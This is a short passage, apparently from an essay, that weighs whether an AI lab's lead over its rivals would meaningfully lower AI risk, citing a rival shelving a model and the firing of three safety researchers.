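A three-month lead spent entirely on safety would lower the risk by only about 1.25 points, which is enough only in the most favorable case. In every other case, Anthropic would have to use its lead much better than its rivals would, or have lowered the risk in other ways, through its research and its influence on law. How much better Anthropic would use a lead is the least certain number, because no company has yet been in the lead when it mattered, and it depends as much on the rivals as on Anthropic. OpenAI's decision to shelve a model makes it look more careful, which makes it less important that Anthropic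 win. The firing of three safety researchers, if their account is right, has the opposite effect.
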